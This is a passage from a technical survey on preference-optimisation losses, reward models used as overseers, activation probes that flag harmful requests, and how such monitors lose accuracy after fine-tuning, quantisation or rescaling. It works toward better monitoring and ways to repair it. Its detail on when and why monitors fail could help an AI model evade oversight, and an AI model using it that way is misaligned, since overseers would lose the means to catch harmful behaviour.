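| Many, 80% for A | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| Many, 99% for A | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| Many, all for A | no finite value | 5.0 |
| One, for A | no finite value | 5.0 |

### What a fixed target leaves out

IPO distinguishes weak preferences from strong ones when each pair has many labels, but with only one label per pair, it gives every recorded winner the same target. On DPO's scale, this target is a gap of 0.5, which corresponds to a preference of 62/38. In *Margin Adaptive DPO*, Rho (2025) agrees that this target usefully restrains training on pairs with an obvious winner, but argues that it may be too cautious on closer pairs, which carry more information.

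The result also depends on the reference model. A log-ratio of 5 multiplies the winner's odds by 148. If the loser was 1,000 times as likely as the winner under the reference model, it is still almost seven times as likely after perfect training.

A good reference policy doesn't avoid the difficulty. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove that a broad family of losses, including DPO and IPO, can't improve the policy on prompts where the reference is poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference is already ideal. Both DPO and IPO depend on the policy only through a quantity h, which is zero when the policy and reference agree, and moving h away from zero can almost always lower the loss further.

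The finite target may not hold over several rounds of training, either. Engineers sometimes collect new comparisons from the latest model and make that model the new reference. If people always prefer A, each round adds another 5 to the log-ratio, so three rounds multiply the original odds by about 3.3 million. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that, for some settings, such loops make the policy collapse toward a single response, or oscillate if preferences form a cycle. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence.

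### How the two losses compare in practice

The best-tuned comparison of DPO and IPO found almost no difference on a simple task. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, trying at least six values of τ and four learning rates for each method. On 500 posts, GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset 91.2% of the time for DPO and 91.4% for IPO, a difference of one summary. On broader instruction-following tasks, the ranking of methods varied with the model and the benchmark, and IPO scored highest on one benchmark with Mistral 7B.

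In contrast, Rho's results on Reddit summaries suggest that IPO did worse than DPO, although Rho didn't compare them directly. Rho trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and compared a new method, MADPO, with each. MADPO won more often than it lost, by 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO and by 65 to 68 points against IPO. Rho tuned τ over three values, which correspond to IPO targets of 5, 10 and 50, so part of IPO's deficit could come from tuning. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the training data usually matter more than small differences between such losses.

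MADPO trains a reward model to estimate how strong each preference is, then reweights the DPO loss to raise the target gap on close pairs and lower it on clear ones. DPO's net win rate against the untrained model was 42–45%. Lowering only the targets on clear pairs increased it to 48–52%, while raising only those on close pairs increased it to 80–83%. Overconfidence on clear pairs therefore explained little of DPO's shortfall on this task.

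The larger gain came from exaggerating weak preferences. If MADPO multiplies the gap for a 60/40 preference by four, the implied preference becomes 84/16. Summaries can therefore improve while the implied preference probabilities become less accurate, and these experiments didn't measure that accuracy. Rho's proof that the gaps have finite targets assumes that the true preference probabilities are known. With only one label per pair, the DPO loss has no minimum at any finite gap, and multiplying it by a positive weight doesn't change that.

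### The reward model as an overseer

During RLHF, the reward model scores far more responses than people could read, so its scores serve as a form of oversight. Choosing the best of several responses to a prompt depends only on the order of their scores. RLHF training also depends on the gaps between scores, because doubling every gap has the same effect as halving τ, the weight on the KL penalty. If overfitting widens a gap from 0.41 to 2, then with τ = 0.1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the favoured response by about 485 million instead of 58.

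Another weakness of thresholds on raw scores is that the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, but an alarm that flags every response with a score below zero depends on that constant, which the training comparisons do not determine.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models. It adds a KL penalty to the reward model's loss and proves that the penalized loss has a single finite optimum for each pair. The proof shows that the reward gap stops growing, but not that the model is calibrated. The five-epoch run by Chen, Malladi and colleagues is more direct evidence that the gap grows, since DPO's τh is an implicit reward gap.

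A gap can also grow for reasons unrelated to the strength of the preference. In the linear model, a gradient step widens a pair's gap in proportion to the squared distance between its two feature vectors. If the responses in one pair are twice as far apart as those in another, the first gap initially grows four times as fast. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) studies this bias in reward models and proposes a normalisation scheme, NormBT, to counter it.

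Engineers can check a reward model's calibration with one label per pair of responses, if the model was not trained on those pairs. They can also use the pairs for temperature scaling, which keeps the order of responses. A temperature above 1 shrinks the differences between rewards, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger in later training.

### Smoothed labels and margins

Label smoothing treats each recorded choice as wrong with some probability ε. For a preference pair, the smoothed loss is

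-(1 - ε) log σ(u) - ε log σ(-u),

and its minimum is at u = log((1 - ε)/ε). With ε = 0.1, the gap stops at 2.2, a confidence of 90%. Like IPO, smoothing gives every pair with a single label the same target. A 60/40 preference would need ε = 0.4, while a 95/5 preference would need 0.05.

Even a finite gap can produce an extreme policy. In DPO with τ = 0.1, a gap of 2.2 multiplies the reference model's odds by about 3.5 billion, compared with 148 for IPO.

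Robust DPO handles noisy labels differently. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that the method's updates combine a term that is larger when the model ranks a pair wrongly, scaled by 1 - ε, with one that is larger when the ranking is right, scaled by ε. This corrects for noise on average across many labels, but both terms push the recorded winner up, so the gap on a pair with one label still grows without limit.

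Other methods try to capture how much better the winner is. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticises the Bradley-Terry loss for treating all pairs alike and proposes a margin that adapts to the pair. Such a loss usually replaces u with u - m, where m is the margin. With many labels, the best gap is then the log-odds plus m. A 60/40 preference with a margin of 1 gives a gap of 1.41, which would be read as an 80% preference if the margin were not subtracted. With one label, the best gap remains infinite.

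### Rewards that point the wrong way

A reward model can be calibrated and still reward the wrong thing. Suppose the longer response wins 70% of the comparisons in a dataset, and a reward model scores responses only by length. If it scores the longer response 0.85 higher, its confidence is 70% and it is right 70% of the time. But a policy trained on its scores will learn to write long responses, including bad ones. Dividing the scores by a temperature changes how strongly training favors length, but the scores still depend only on length.

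*Patterning in Practice* (2026) addresses this problem in a reward model that had learned surface cues. The cues predicted the winning response in the training data, so a held-out sample of the same data wouldn't expose them. The remedy is to estimate how each training pair affects the model's loss on a separate benchmark, reweight the pairs and retrain.

Performance on held-out pairs can also improve while the policy gets worse. In *Ultra-DPO* (2026), DPO's accuracy on held-out comparisons kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, but the policy's win rate against the reference peaked and then fell. Chen, Malladi and colleagues saw the win rate decline while the test loss was still falling, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the decline.

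*Preference learning made easy* (2025) explains how the DPO loss can fall while the policy gets worse. An update can improve the ranking of response A over response B while making the policy more likely to produce a third response, worse than both, that nobody compared. The loss still falls because it covers only A and B. In the RLHF run in *Ultra-DPO*, reward and win rate rose together throughout, although DPO achieved higher win rates while both policies were still close to the reference. RLHF scores the responses that the current policy writes, so it can penalise the third response if the reward model gives it a low score. An overseer needs new human comparisons of the current policy's responses to check whether the reward model does this.

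## Activation monitors on language models

Unlike a reward model, which scores finished text, an activation monitor scores the internal state of the model that produced it. Growing weights could harm such a monitor in two ways. First, most monitors are logistic classifiers trained on separable data, so their own weights can grow. Second, further training changes the language model, and a monitor that isn't retrained may then score its activations incorrectly.

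### The monitor's own weights

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos trained linear probes to recognise harmful requests on the 450 prompts of XSTest, a test set whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words. Each prompt supplied between 3,584 and 5,120 activations, depending on the model. Data with so many more dimensions than examples are almost always linearly separable, so only regularisation or early stopping keeps the probe's weight norm finite.

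Probe builders usually choose L2 regularisation. The software library scikit-learn sets its strength with a number C, and a larger C means a weaker penalty. For n training examples, C corresponds to a penalty strength λ of 1/(Cn) on the average loss. Tsatsos used the default, C = 1, so λ was about 0.002. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used C = 0.01 with 1,600 statements, so λ was about 0.06, 28 times as large.

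A simple case shows how much this choice matters. Both papers standardise each activation to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training set, so a vector of 4,096 activations has a length of about 64. If all the training vectors have length 64 and are at right angles to one another, each example's margin m satisfies m(1 + exp(m)) = 4,096C.

| C | Margin of every training example | Confidence in every training label |
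|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 93.5% |
| 1 | 6.5 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 10.6 | 99.997% |

The labels don't appear in the equation, so the probe would be just as confident if they were assigned at random. Real activations share structure, which changes the numbers, but a probe's confidence and AUC on its own training data are still poor evidence that it generalises. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* keeps a probe only if its training AUC is at least 0.95, which a probe can achieve by memorising. The paper also tests probes on held-out data, which is more informative.

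### Rescaled scores and fixed thresholds

Multiplying a probe's weights and constant term by a positive number preserves the order of the inputs, and therefore the AUC. But it changes the probabilities, and with them the set of inputs above any fixed threshold other than 0.5. (A probability of 0.5 means a score of zero, which rescaling leaves in place.)

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, centred on 2 for harmful requests and on -2 for harmless ones. An alarm goes off when the probe's estimated probability of harm exceeds 0.9, which means a score above 2.2.

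| Weights | AUC | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.97 | 6% | 0.001% |
| Original | 0.97 | 45% | 0.26% |
| Doubled | 0.97 | 73% | 1.9% |

Retraining this probe with a different C, or for longer, could therefore make it raise alarms often instead of rarely, without improving its ability to tell the two groups apart.

Rounding causes another problem when false alarms must be very rare. In bf16, the probability for any score above about 5.5 rounds to exactly 1, as in the small networks. With doubled weights, about 73 in every 100,000 harmless requests and 30% of harmful ones exceed that score, so they all receive the same probability. An overseer who can accept only 10 false alarms per 100,000 harmless requests then has no usable threshold, because even the highest possible threshold, 1, produces about 73. Setting the threshold on the raw score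 avoids these ties.

A threshold can also fail because the inputs change. Tsatsos set one that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from OR-Bench, another public test set. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) chose a threshold that had a 5% false-alarm rate on one collection of harmless prompts and a 27% rate on the safe prompts in XSTest.

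### Mean-difference probes

A mean-difference probe doesn't require choosing C. Its weight vector is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones, often scaled to length 1. The vector is computed directly from these averages, so there is no training during which its norm could grow.

A difference-of-means probe is closely related to a logistic probe. When the weights are zero, the logistic loss has the same slope on every example. If the two classes are the same size, the first step of gradient descent therefore points exactly along the difference between the class averages. A very strong L2 penalty keeps the weights near zero and gives the same direction. As the penalty weakens or training continues, the direction turns toward the max-margin solution.

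Alpman and Altun compared the two kinds of probe by moving them between six language models from four families. They fitted a rotation from one model's activations to another's on 600 ordinary, unlabeled sentences. They chose C for the logistic probes by cross-validation on the source model's data.

The mean-difference probes transferred better than the logistic probes on three of the four main tasks. In the first 12 pairs of models, their AUC was 0.970 against 0.911 on XSTest, 0.824 against 0.802 on truthfulness, and 0.776 against 0.705 on mathematics problems. Both reached 0.978 on the fourth task. The gap on XSTest was larger with the threshold set for a practical 5% false alarm rate. Across all 30 pairs, mean-difference probes then caught 81% of unsafe prompts, compared with 51% for logistic probes.

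The main exception was prompt injection, in which text given to a model contains instructions meant to hijack it. When Alpman and Altun trained on one prompt-injection dataset and tested on another, the logistic probes scored 0.835 and the mean-difference probes 0.781. Mean-difference probes can also be less accurate on the original model. On truthfulness, replacing a slightly more flexible probe with the mean difference lowered the AUC on the original model from 0.93 to 0.87 and raised the AUC after transfer from 0.81 to 0.82.

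Alpman and Altun attribute much of the advantage to directions in which the activations vary little. A weakly regularised probe can put large weights on these directions, but they are hard to estimate from a few hundred examples and differ more between models. More training data didn't close the gap on any of the four tasks, which suggests that small samples weren't the whole problem. On XSTest the gap widened, partly because cross-validation chose an even weaker penalty.

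### Frozen monitors after a model update

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tests what happens to a fixed monitor when the model changes. The study covers two language models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and four monitors, which flag harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts from XSTest that a model should refuse.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. The other seven were forms of fine-tuning. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Engineers can keep this addition separate or merge it into the weights. QLoRA trains the same kind of addition on top of a quantised model.

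Duan trained each probe on the original model at six layers, with five random samples of the training data. Each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and sample is one cell. Duan planned 2,880 cells but had only 2,520, because three kinds of quantisation were available only for Qwen.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
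| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | 480 | -0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation | 240 | -0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | -0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | -0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | -0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | -0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Of all quantisation cells, 1.9% lost 0.05 or more. Separate and merged LoRA broke almost exactly the same monitors, so the damage came from the weight change, not from how the model was served. Duan suggests that the difference arises because quantisation aims to preserve a model's behaviour, whereas fine-tuning aims to change it.

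The four monitors also differed widely. In the next table, recall is the share of true cases a monitor catches when its threshold is set to give false alarms on 1% of negative examples.

| Monitor | Median original AUC | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall, in percentage points | AUC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | -0.024 | -10.0 | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | -0.014 | -11.7 | 21.0% |
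| Personal information | 0.848 | -0.089 | -6.7 | 57.1% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | -0.005 | -3.3 | 7.9% |

These medians understate the typical loss after fine-tuning, because a third of the cells behind them are quantisation cells. AUC alone can also mislead. The high-stakes monitor lost only 0.014 of AUC but nearly 12 points of recall, because a strict threshold depends on the few highest-scoring negatives, which hardly affect the AUC. These recall figures are rough, since each test set had at most about 150 negative examples and a 1% false-alarm rate therefore amounts to one or two prompts. They also apply only if someone resets the threshold after the update. An overseer who keeps the old threshold could do better or worse.

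The monitor for personal information was the most fragile, and fine-tuning the model to remove personal information damaged it most. But fine-tuning on refusals left the refusal monitor fairly stable, so training that targets a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the monitor for that behaviour.

Duan could partly predict the failures from properties of the original model and probe. For a type of update absent from the predictor's training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. The probe's weight norm was one of many inputs to the predictor, but Duan didn't measure its separate contribution.

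### Realigning the activations

When Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cells, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The updated models still encoded the information, but the old probes' directions no longer matched it.

This suggests a repair that needs no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new versions of a model, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the unchanged probe to the mapped activations. In a test of 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them. The standard for success was lenient: a repair had to recover half of the lost AUC or bring it back above 0.70. But recovery was often much better. The monitor for personal information started at an AUC of 0.855, lost between 0.13 and 0.15, and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861. Maps fitted on wrongly paired prompts failed badly,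 so the success wasn't an artefact of fitting.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found much faster decay while a model was still training, with probes falling to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map, which combines a linear map with a constant shift, restored them in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, and recovering the rest required stretching or mixing a further 16 to 64 directions. Dingeto's training experiments used synthetic data and a 160-million-parameter model, so the speed of the decay may not carry over to large models.

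Realignment fails if the information becomes harder to read. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at every checkpoint fell to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the drop, far less than in Duan's experiment.

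Alpman and Altun found that a rotation worked better than more flexible maps for translating activations between different models, even though the flexible maps matched activations more closely on the sentences used for fitting. Ridge regression, for example, shrank the directions that vary least in ordinary text seven times as much as the main ones, and some probes rely on those low-variance directions. Dingeto's results favour the more flexible map, but they concern two versions of one model. An engineer should choose between maps by testing the monitor with each one, because a close match between activations doesn't guarantee that the monitor works.

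Dingeto also tried to keep information readable by adding small classifiers to the language model's training. When the targets were 64 chosen words, fresh probes detected them with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the classifiers, and language-modelling loss barely increased. After the classifiers were removed, this advantage disappeared within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Because Dingeto measured it with fresh probes, the result doesn't show that a frozen probe would have kept working.

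### Probes that lasted

Tsatsos found much less damage than Duan did. Probes trained on four base models had about the same AUC on two kinds of successor models. One kind was tuned to follow instructions, and the other was trained on 800,000 examples selected with the help of a stronger reasoning model. On XSTest, the AUC changed by between -0.011 and +0.027, although the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

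A turn of that size lowers a probe's AUC less than one might expect. If each class forms a round cloud of points, a probe that is off by an angle θ retains a fraction cos θ of the separation between the clouds, measured in standard deviations. For the reasoning model based on Llama-3.1-8B, the angle was 35 degrees and a freshly trained probe had an AUC of 0.930. The formula predicts 0.886 for the old probe, and Tsatsos measured 0.897. Part of the turn was probably in directions that the probe ignores, which would explain the higher measured value.

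The false-positive rate changed more than the AUC. At their default threshold, the original probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. On the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%, though their AUC on OR-Bench had changed by no more than 0.042. An overseer who checked only the AUC would have missed the extra false alarms.

Tsatsos's results may differ from Duan's partly because the two used activations from different positions. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of a plain prompt, while Duan used the last token of a chat-format prompt, just before the model answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes that detect a text's authorship. Within the text itself, moving a probe between a base model and its post-trained version reduced separation by at most 0.15 standard deviations on average, which would lower an AUC of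 0.92 to about 0.90. At the last position, even probes trained on the post-trained model worked less well than before post-training in four of six model families. Tsatsos also chose the best layer for each probe, whereas Duan's figures include layers where a monitor was fragile.

The most durable probes predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026), a probe of this kind trained at step 200,000 of pretraining had an AUC of 0.764 at that step and 0.751 at the final checkpoint, more than a million steps later. In a second model, the AUC fell from 0.781 to 0.743 between step 400,000 and step 2,627,000.

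These probes were small neural networks that read activations from every layer. Linear probes averaged only 0.58 in a comparison at step 800,000. The task may also transfer more easily between checkpoints, because questions that are hard for an early version of a model tend to be hard for later ones. A probe can therefore do well by recognising difficult questions, whatever the state of the model. Consistent with this explanation, when Liu and colleagues added random noise to the weights, the model's average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe's prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46 and its AUC stayed above 0.75. A monitor for deception or harmful requests can't rely on such a stable cue.

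### Angles instead of coordinates

In October 2026, Bakker and Louizos proposed monitors that don't depend on a model's own coordinates (*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*). They describe each activation vector by its angles to the activation vectors of a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. Angles don't depend on length, so multiplying all the activations by the same number has no effect. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (10, 10) are both at 45 degrees to (1, 0).

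One version uses the activations of a single layer, and another joins the activations of several layers into one vector before computing the angles. Bakker and Louizos trained both versions and ordinary probes on XSTest, then fine-tuned two Qwen models on refusals with LoRA or QLoRA. The table shows the change in AUC, in percentage points, across four training set-ups for each model.

| Model | Ordinary probes | Angles, single layer | Angles, six layers joined |
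|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | -8.0 to -9.8 | -4.0 to -7.4 | -3.3 to -4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | -4.8 to -8.1 | -6.5 to -13.0 | -0.1 to -1.2 |

The joined version held up far better than ordinary probes. It also transferred well to many other models, keeping at least 85% of its above-chance AUC on average, but it sometimes failed completely. A transferred probe for the correctness of mathematical solutions scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while one trained on that model scored 0.79. Alpman and Altun's rotations worked better for moving monitors between models. At a 5% false-alarm rate, mean-difference probes caught 81% of unsafe XSTest prompts with their rotations and 41% with joined angles.

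### Whether norm growth causes the drift

Cross-entropy can keep enlarging a model's weights, and monitors often fail after further training. Several facts count against the simplest link between the two, which is that weight growth causes the failures.

If every activation at a layer grows by the same factor, a frozen linear probe's scores can change, but their order stays the same. AUC depends only on that order, so the AUC losses that Duan and Dingeto measured must have another cause. Uniform growth can still change which inputs trigger an alarm, even when the threshold is a probability of 0.5 (a score of 0), because the probe's constant term doesn't grow with the activations. For example, if an input contributes 1.9 to the score and the constant is -2, the total is -0.1, just below the threshold. If the activations grow by 20%, the contribution becomes 2.28, the total rises to 0.28, and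 the alarm goes off.

Normalisation layers also remove much of the effect of larger weights, as they do during pretraining. The experiment with angles is more direct evidence. If larger activations were the main problem, measuring angles at a single layer should have solved it, but for the 7-billion-parameter model that version did worse than ordinary probes. (The comparison is imperfect, because switching to angles changes more than the sensitivity to length.) The timing doesn't fit either, because unbounded growth is slow and matters most late in training. Ordinary probes lost between 5 and 10 points after fine-tuning on just 256 examples, and doubling the number of examples didn't consistently make the drop larger.

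Uneven growth across layers could still affect most probes, because they read the running total of the layers' outputs, and that total changes direction when some outputs grow more than others. If one layer contributes (3, 0) and another contributes (0, 3), the total is (3, 3), at 45 degrees to the first axis. If only the second contribution doubles, the total becomes (3, 6), at 63 degrees, and normalising its length doesn't restore the original direction. In T5, norms grew faster in later layers. Continued training can also reorganise a representation directly, as in neural collapse, whether or not the norms grow.

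In the closest thing to a causal experiment, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models with up to 4 billion parameters, varying only the strength of weight decay (*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*). They then trained new linear probes to recognise the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles. In all five groups of models, the probes were generally more accurate at every layer when weight decay was stronger.

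This supports a link between regularisation and readable representations. However, Han and colleagues trained a new probe for each model, so the experiment doesn't test whether an existing probe stays accurate when its model is trained further. Weight decay also reduced overfitting and simplified the attention matrices in those models, and it is known to alter how fast a network learns. Any of these effects, rather than the smaller weights, could have made the probes more accurate.

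No published study appears to isolate norm growth, or the choice of loss function, as a cause of monitor drift. A suitable experiment would train copies of a model from one checkpoint on the same data, one normally and another with its weights rescaled after every step to hold their norm fixed, as Truong did with small networks. If frozen probes decayed equally in both, norm growth would not be the cause. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that cross-entropy breaks monitors by enlarging weights is a conjecture, and the existing evidence mostly points to changes in direction.

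### Checks after an update

An overseer should retest the monitor after any fine-tuning, even fine-tuning unrelated to what the monitor detects. After quantisation, a spot check is usually enough. The overseer should keep a set of labelled prompts for these tests, along with their activations in the old model, because the monitor cannot be realigned once both those activations and the old model are gone.

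The overseer can diagnose the problem by comparing raw scores on the same prompts before and after the update. If the new scores are roughly an increasing linear function of the old ones, the ranking is intact and a new threshold is enough. If the order has changed, the probe needs realignment. If the realigned probe still performs badly, the overseer can retrain it with new labels. Poor results after retraining suggest that the layer no longer encodes the condition in a form a linear probe can read, so the overseer may need to use another layer or another kind of monitor.

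The threshold needs its own test even when the AUC is high. Harmless prompts from the monitor's actual use are enough to set the false-alarm rate, but measuring how many real cases the monitor catches also requires labelled examples of those cases. Strict thresholds take a lot of data to test. If 300 independent harmless prompts produce no false alarms, the overseer can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such prompts, again with no false alarms.

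## Replacing cross-entropy with other losses

Cross-entropy rewards ever larger logits. Replacing it with a loss that doesn't can stop the growth, but that alone doesn't make a model's probabilities accurate. Models trained with focal loss, which never stops the growth, are often better calibrated than models trained with losses that do.

### Where each loss has its minimum

Label smoothing keeps cross-entropy but changes the labels. It takes a share α of the target probability and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the others. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the targets, so the best gap between the correct logit and each other logit is log(0.91/0.01) = log 91, or about 4.5. A larger gap raises the loss. (Some versions spread α over the wrong classes only, which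 gives log 81, or 4.4.)

Squared loss treats the label as a number to predict. With labels y of +1 or -1, the loss on a score s is (s - y)², which is lowest at s = y. IPO uses a loss of this kind, which gives it a finite target for preference pairs. Hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is 1 - u when the margin u is below 1 and zero otherwise. Once every example has a margin of at least 1, increasing the margins doesn't reduce the loss further.

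The Brier score is also a squared error, but it compares the labels with the softmax probabilities instead of the raw scores. No finite logits give a probability of exactly 1, so the Brier score has no finite optimum on an example with a fixed label. Focal loss has no finite optimum on such an example either. It multiplies the cross-entropy -log p by (1 - p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct class. At a large margin u, both 1 - p and -log p are close to exp(-u), so focal loss shrinks like exp(-(γ + 1)u).

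The table gives the best score for one input with two classes. The middle columns cover a label that is always +1 and a label that is +1 in 90% of cases.

| Loss | Best score, label always +1 | Best score, 90% of labels +1 | Implied probability in the 90% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | no finite value | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Brier score | no finite value | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | no finite value | 0.82 | 0.69 |
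| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 2.94 | 1.82 | 0.86 |
| Squared loss on scores | 1 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Hinge loss | 1 or more | 1 | none |

A loss is *proper* if its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one (Fujisawa and Futami). Cross-entropy and the Brier score are proper. Focal loss isn't, as Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge, because the prediction that minimizes it is closer to 0.5 than the true probability is. The score that minimizes expected hinge loss is 1 whether 60% or 99% of the labels are +1. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the scores of support vector machines, which use hinge loss, as abstract measures of confidence that aren't probabilities and are generally uncalibrated.

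Logit normalisation limits the scale of the logits directly by dividing each example's logit vector by its length and multiplying the result by a fixed number s. With ten classes, the correct logit can then exceed the others by at most 1.054s, so confidence can't exceed 0.88 if s is 4 or 0.9998 if s is 10. Cross-entropy still pushes every training example toward that limit, so the choice of s largely determines the model's confidence on the training data, much as the choice of weight decay strength does.

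### Slower growth

Under focal loss and the Brier score, the logits still grow, but more slowly than under cross-entropy. With gradient descent, the margin grows like log t for cross-entropy, half as fast for the Brier score, and 1/(γ + 1) times as fast for focal loss. The next table uses the earlier example with one weight and one input, with the weight starting at zero and trained in small steps. Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

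| Loss | Score (probability) at time 10,000 | Score (probability) at time 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 9.2 (0.9999) | 13.8 (0.999999) |
| Brier score | 5.6 (0.996) | 7.9 (0.9996) |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 3.8 (0.977) | 5.3 (0.995) |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 2.9 (0.95) | 2.9 (0.95) |

Cross-entropy reaches a score of 5.3 at a time of about 210, and focal loss takes roughly 5,000 times as long. In a run of ordinary length, growth this slow can be almost as good as no growth.

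Mukhoti and colleagues express the difference as a factor by which focal loss multiplies cross-entropy's gradient in the last layer:

(1 - p)^γ - γp(1 - p)^(γ-1) log p.

For γ = 2, focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by 1.16 when p, the predicted probability of the correct class, is 0.2, by 0.60 when p is 0.5 and by 0.03 when p is 0.9. Its gradient is therefore larger than cross-entropy's on badly fitted examples and much smaller on well-fitted ones. This explains why, in image classifiers, the last layer's norm was at first larger under focal loss and later larger under cross-entropy.

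They also compared the two losses on a linear classifier with two weights, trained on 4,000 points after flipping 10% of the labels. Both losses led to almost the same decision boundary, but cross-entropy produced a much longer weight vector. The classifier trained with cross-entropy was more than 90% confident in nearly all of its mistakes, while the one trained with focal loss was much less confident in its mistakes. Since the boundaries were almost the same, the difference in confidence comes from the length of the weight vector.

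### A finite optimum and good calibration

Xie and colleagues compared the losses on a ResNet-50, using α = 0.05 for label smoothing and γ = 2 for focal loss. Each entry gives the ECE, with accuracy in brackets, averaged over three runs.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.36% (94.6%) | 9.19% (76.8%) | 5.54% (64.5%) |
| Label smoothing | 3.74% (94.8%) | 3.96% (76.8%) | 3.78% (63.6%) |
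| Focal loss | 1.81% (94.4%) | 1.77% (75.9%) | 1.57% (62.9%) |

Focal loss had the lowest ECE on all three datasets although it has no finite optimum. Label smoothing has one, yet on CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse than plain cross-entropy. A finite optimum in the loss is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good calibration. (Xie and colleagues used weight decay throughout, which gives all three losses a finite optimum in the end, so the table doesn't show what any of them does in the limit.)

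Label smoothing is limited because it sets the same target for every example. Suppose a model correctly classifies all of 90 clear images and half of 10 ambiguous ones, for an accuracy of 95%. If it gives every image a confidence of 0.95, its ECE is zero, but its confidence is 5 points too low on the clear images and 45 points too high on the ambiguous ones. A reviewer who asked for the least confident cases would get a random selection.

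In Xie and colleagues' tests on language models, cancellation of this kind may have made label smoothing look better calibrated than it was. When they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, label smoothing had an ECE of 3.8% and focal loss had 4.3%. They also computed ECE with equal numbers of predictions in each bin, which divides the crowded high-confidence range more finely. By that measure, label smoothing had the higher error, at 5.4% compared with 4.9% for focal loss. The order also reversed on SciQ, but the two measures almost agreed for cross-entropy.

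The fixed confidence target in label smoothing can also be too low. With four answer options and α = 0.05, the target is about 0.96, but Qwen3-8B-Base answered 97.4% of ARC-Easy questions correctly after fine-tuning with label smoothing. Its ECE was 3.9%, compared with 2.4% under cross-entropy and 1.2% under focal loss.

### When focal loss is underconfident

Focal loss can cause two errors in confidence that offset each other. Suppose 90% of people would call a blurry photo a shirt. A network trained on many people's labels for the photo minimises focal loss with γ = 2 at a probability of 0.69, which is too low. If the photo has only one label, the probability instead rises slowly toward 1, which is too high. It passes 0.90 on the way, and its final value depends on γ, the data and the length of training.

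The table gives Mukhoti and colleagues' ECE before temperature scaling, with the best temperature in brackets. A best temperature above 1 means the network was overconfident overall, and one below 1 means it was underconfident.

| Model and data | Cross-entropy | Brier score | Label smoothing, α = 0.05 | Focal loss, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.4% (2.5) | 1.8% (1.1) | 3.0% (0.9) | 1.5% (1.1) |
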